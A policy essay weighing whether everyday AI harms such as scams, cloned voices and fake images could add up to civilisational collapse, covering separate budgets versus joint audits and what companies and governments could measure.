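In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that present harms and existential risks are connected, because many smaller harms from AI could gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Most writing on existential risk is instead about one decisive event, such as a superintelligent machine taking over.

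In one scenario set in 2040, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance has damaged trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

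If this is right, work on ordinary harm is partly work on catastrophic risk. But the scenario doesn't show that ordinary harm alone would be enough to cause the collapse. Its imagined world of 2040 also includes dramatic threats, such as AI-designed pathogens and a simultaneous attack on power grids across three continents. Preventing those might avert the collapse even if nobody reduced fraud or disinformation.

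Kasirzadeh answers two other objections. The first is that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That is true, but connections also help people respond, as they did when vaccines were distributed. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and that governments should watch for early warning signs. This is a good case for research, but it can't yet guide a budget, because nobody knows which signs to watch or how much damage would be too much.

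Many ordinary harms may also add up without making one another worse. A thousand stolen payments of $500 cost $500,000, but the thousandth victim may be no worse off than if the other 999 thefts had never happened. Cloned voices are a more plausible example of harm that compounds, since people who no longer trust a familiar voice may ignore a real call for help or a real warning from their bank.

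Small interactions between harms can make a large difference over time. Suppose a society suffers 1,000 disruptions, each of which would do one unit of damage by itself. If each makes the next half a percent worse, the total is about 29,000 units rather than 1,000. If people instead learn from each disruption, so that the next does half a percent less damage, the total is only about 200. No existing study could measure an effect of half a percent, so reasonable people can disagree about whether ordinary harms are leading to something worse.

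Li and colleagues make the more modest claim that slow harms get too little attention because no single event reveals them and it is hard to tell what AI contributed. This claim is easier to accept because it doesn't rank these harms above existential threats.

### Separate budgets or joint audits

If an organisation can't agree on priorities, it can give each kind of harm its own budget and forbid transfers between them, much as the Police Foundation wants for fraud in British policing. Separate budgets can prevent less harm overall than a shared one, but a manager with a shared budget who has to justify every fraud investigator against a possible pandemic may never hire one.

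Separate budgets work badly for shared safeguards. Suppose a monitoring system costs $10 million a year and would prevent $7 million of fraud and $7 million of expected harm from catastrophes. Neither the fraud team nor the biosecurity team will buy it, because it costs more than it saves either of them. The company would gain $4 million, so it needs a third budget for shared systems, or someone with the authority to make both teams pay.

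Auditors could instead check how a company handles both kinds of harm. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts examine confidential information at leading AI companies and publish their conclusions. The audits would cover misuse such as fraud, child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent, as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They would also cover dangerous behaviour by AI systems, theft of models and data, and social effects such as emotional dependence.

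Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered all of them except incidents that did little harm or involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. They judge that company policies and the laws in California and New York cover misuse only partially, and that the EU's code of practice covers it fully. Their judgement of the EU code seems generous, since the framework OpenAI wrote partly to comply with it includes manipulation but not everyday scams.

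One proposal is for auditors to examine whole companies, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. For example, an auditor might confirm that a company's main chatbot refuses to make sexual images of real people, but never test a less prominent image tool that makes them. Auditors would also see governance records, interview staff and learn how the company allocates its computing power, so they might be able to estimate how much effort the company puts into each threat. Outsiders currently can't do this.

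A company could pass such an audit and still spend its money in the wrong places. Auditors would check its practices against its own policies, the law and industry standards, but these don't determine whether its next analyst should work on scams or pathogens. With so many risks to cover, auditors could also end up following a long checklist and examining each risk superficially. The proposal also deliberately leaves out broad social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, so the audit would miss some of the slow damage that worries Kasirzadeh.

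### A company's choices

A company first has to decide what to measure. It could record staff time and spending for each threat, and list shared systems such as monitoring software separately so that nobody can credit them to whichever cause is popular. It also needs to know what its safeguards miss, which it could learn by reviewing a small random sample of accounts it hasn't banned, if it protects those users' privacy.

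The minimum should cover harms that come from the company's own products and that others can't easily stop, such as fake sexual images and voices cloned without consent. It should also include tests for severe dangers before each release. Defining the minimum by results is better than defining it by spending, because a company can spend $20 million on image safety and achieve little. An auditor can test a promise that no more than one in a thousand attempts to undress someone in a photograph will succeed.

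The company should then write down, before it has results, which findings would lead it to change its spending. If a controlled test showed that cloned voices made a scam far more successful, while better scripts barely helped, the fraud team should get more people to work on audio and fewer to work on text. If an open-weight model caught up with the company's own model at hacking, refusals by the company's model would prevent less harm, and some of the money for them should go to helping defenders. A test that found no danger would justify a cut only if it was good enough to detect a danger that existed.

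### A government's choices

Governments can measure things that no company sees. They could survey fraud victims every year with the same questions, including a direct one about AI, to tell a real trend from a change in method. For slower harms, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do for risks to the whole banking system. The proposal combines this network with central oversight of the most advanced AI.

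At a minimum, a government should provide services that people need whatever experts conclude about catastrophic risk, such as police who investigate fraud and somewhere for blackmailed teenagers to get help. It should also make sure all companies adopt protections that fail when only some do, such as DNA sellers screening orders for pathogens.

A government can also design its policies to produce evidence. Britain's rule on reimbursing scam victims lacked a comparison group. If the government later makes online platforms share the cost, it could start with some platforms and add the others after a year. A large difference in scams between the two groups would justify more effort on liability, and no difference would suggest that the money should go elsewhere.

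The most useful evidence on advanced hacking would come from a test of the models against active defenders, which is still missing. If a good security team usually stopped the models, a government should pay for monitoring at hospitals and utilities that can't afford it. If the models usually got past the team, the money would do more good spent on testing new models before release and keeping the most dangerous ones away from criminals while defenders catch up.
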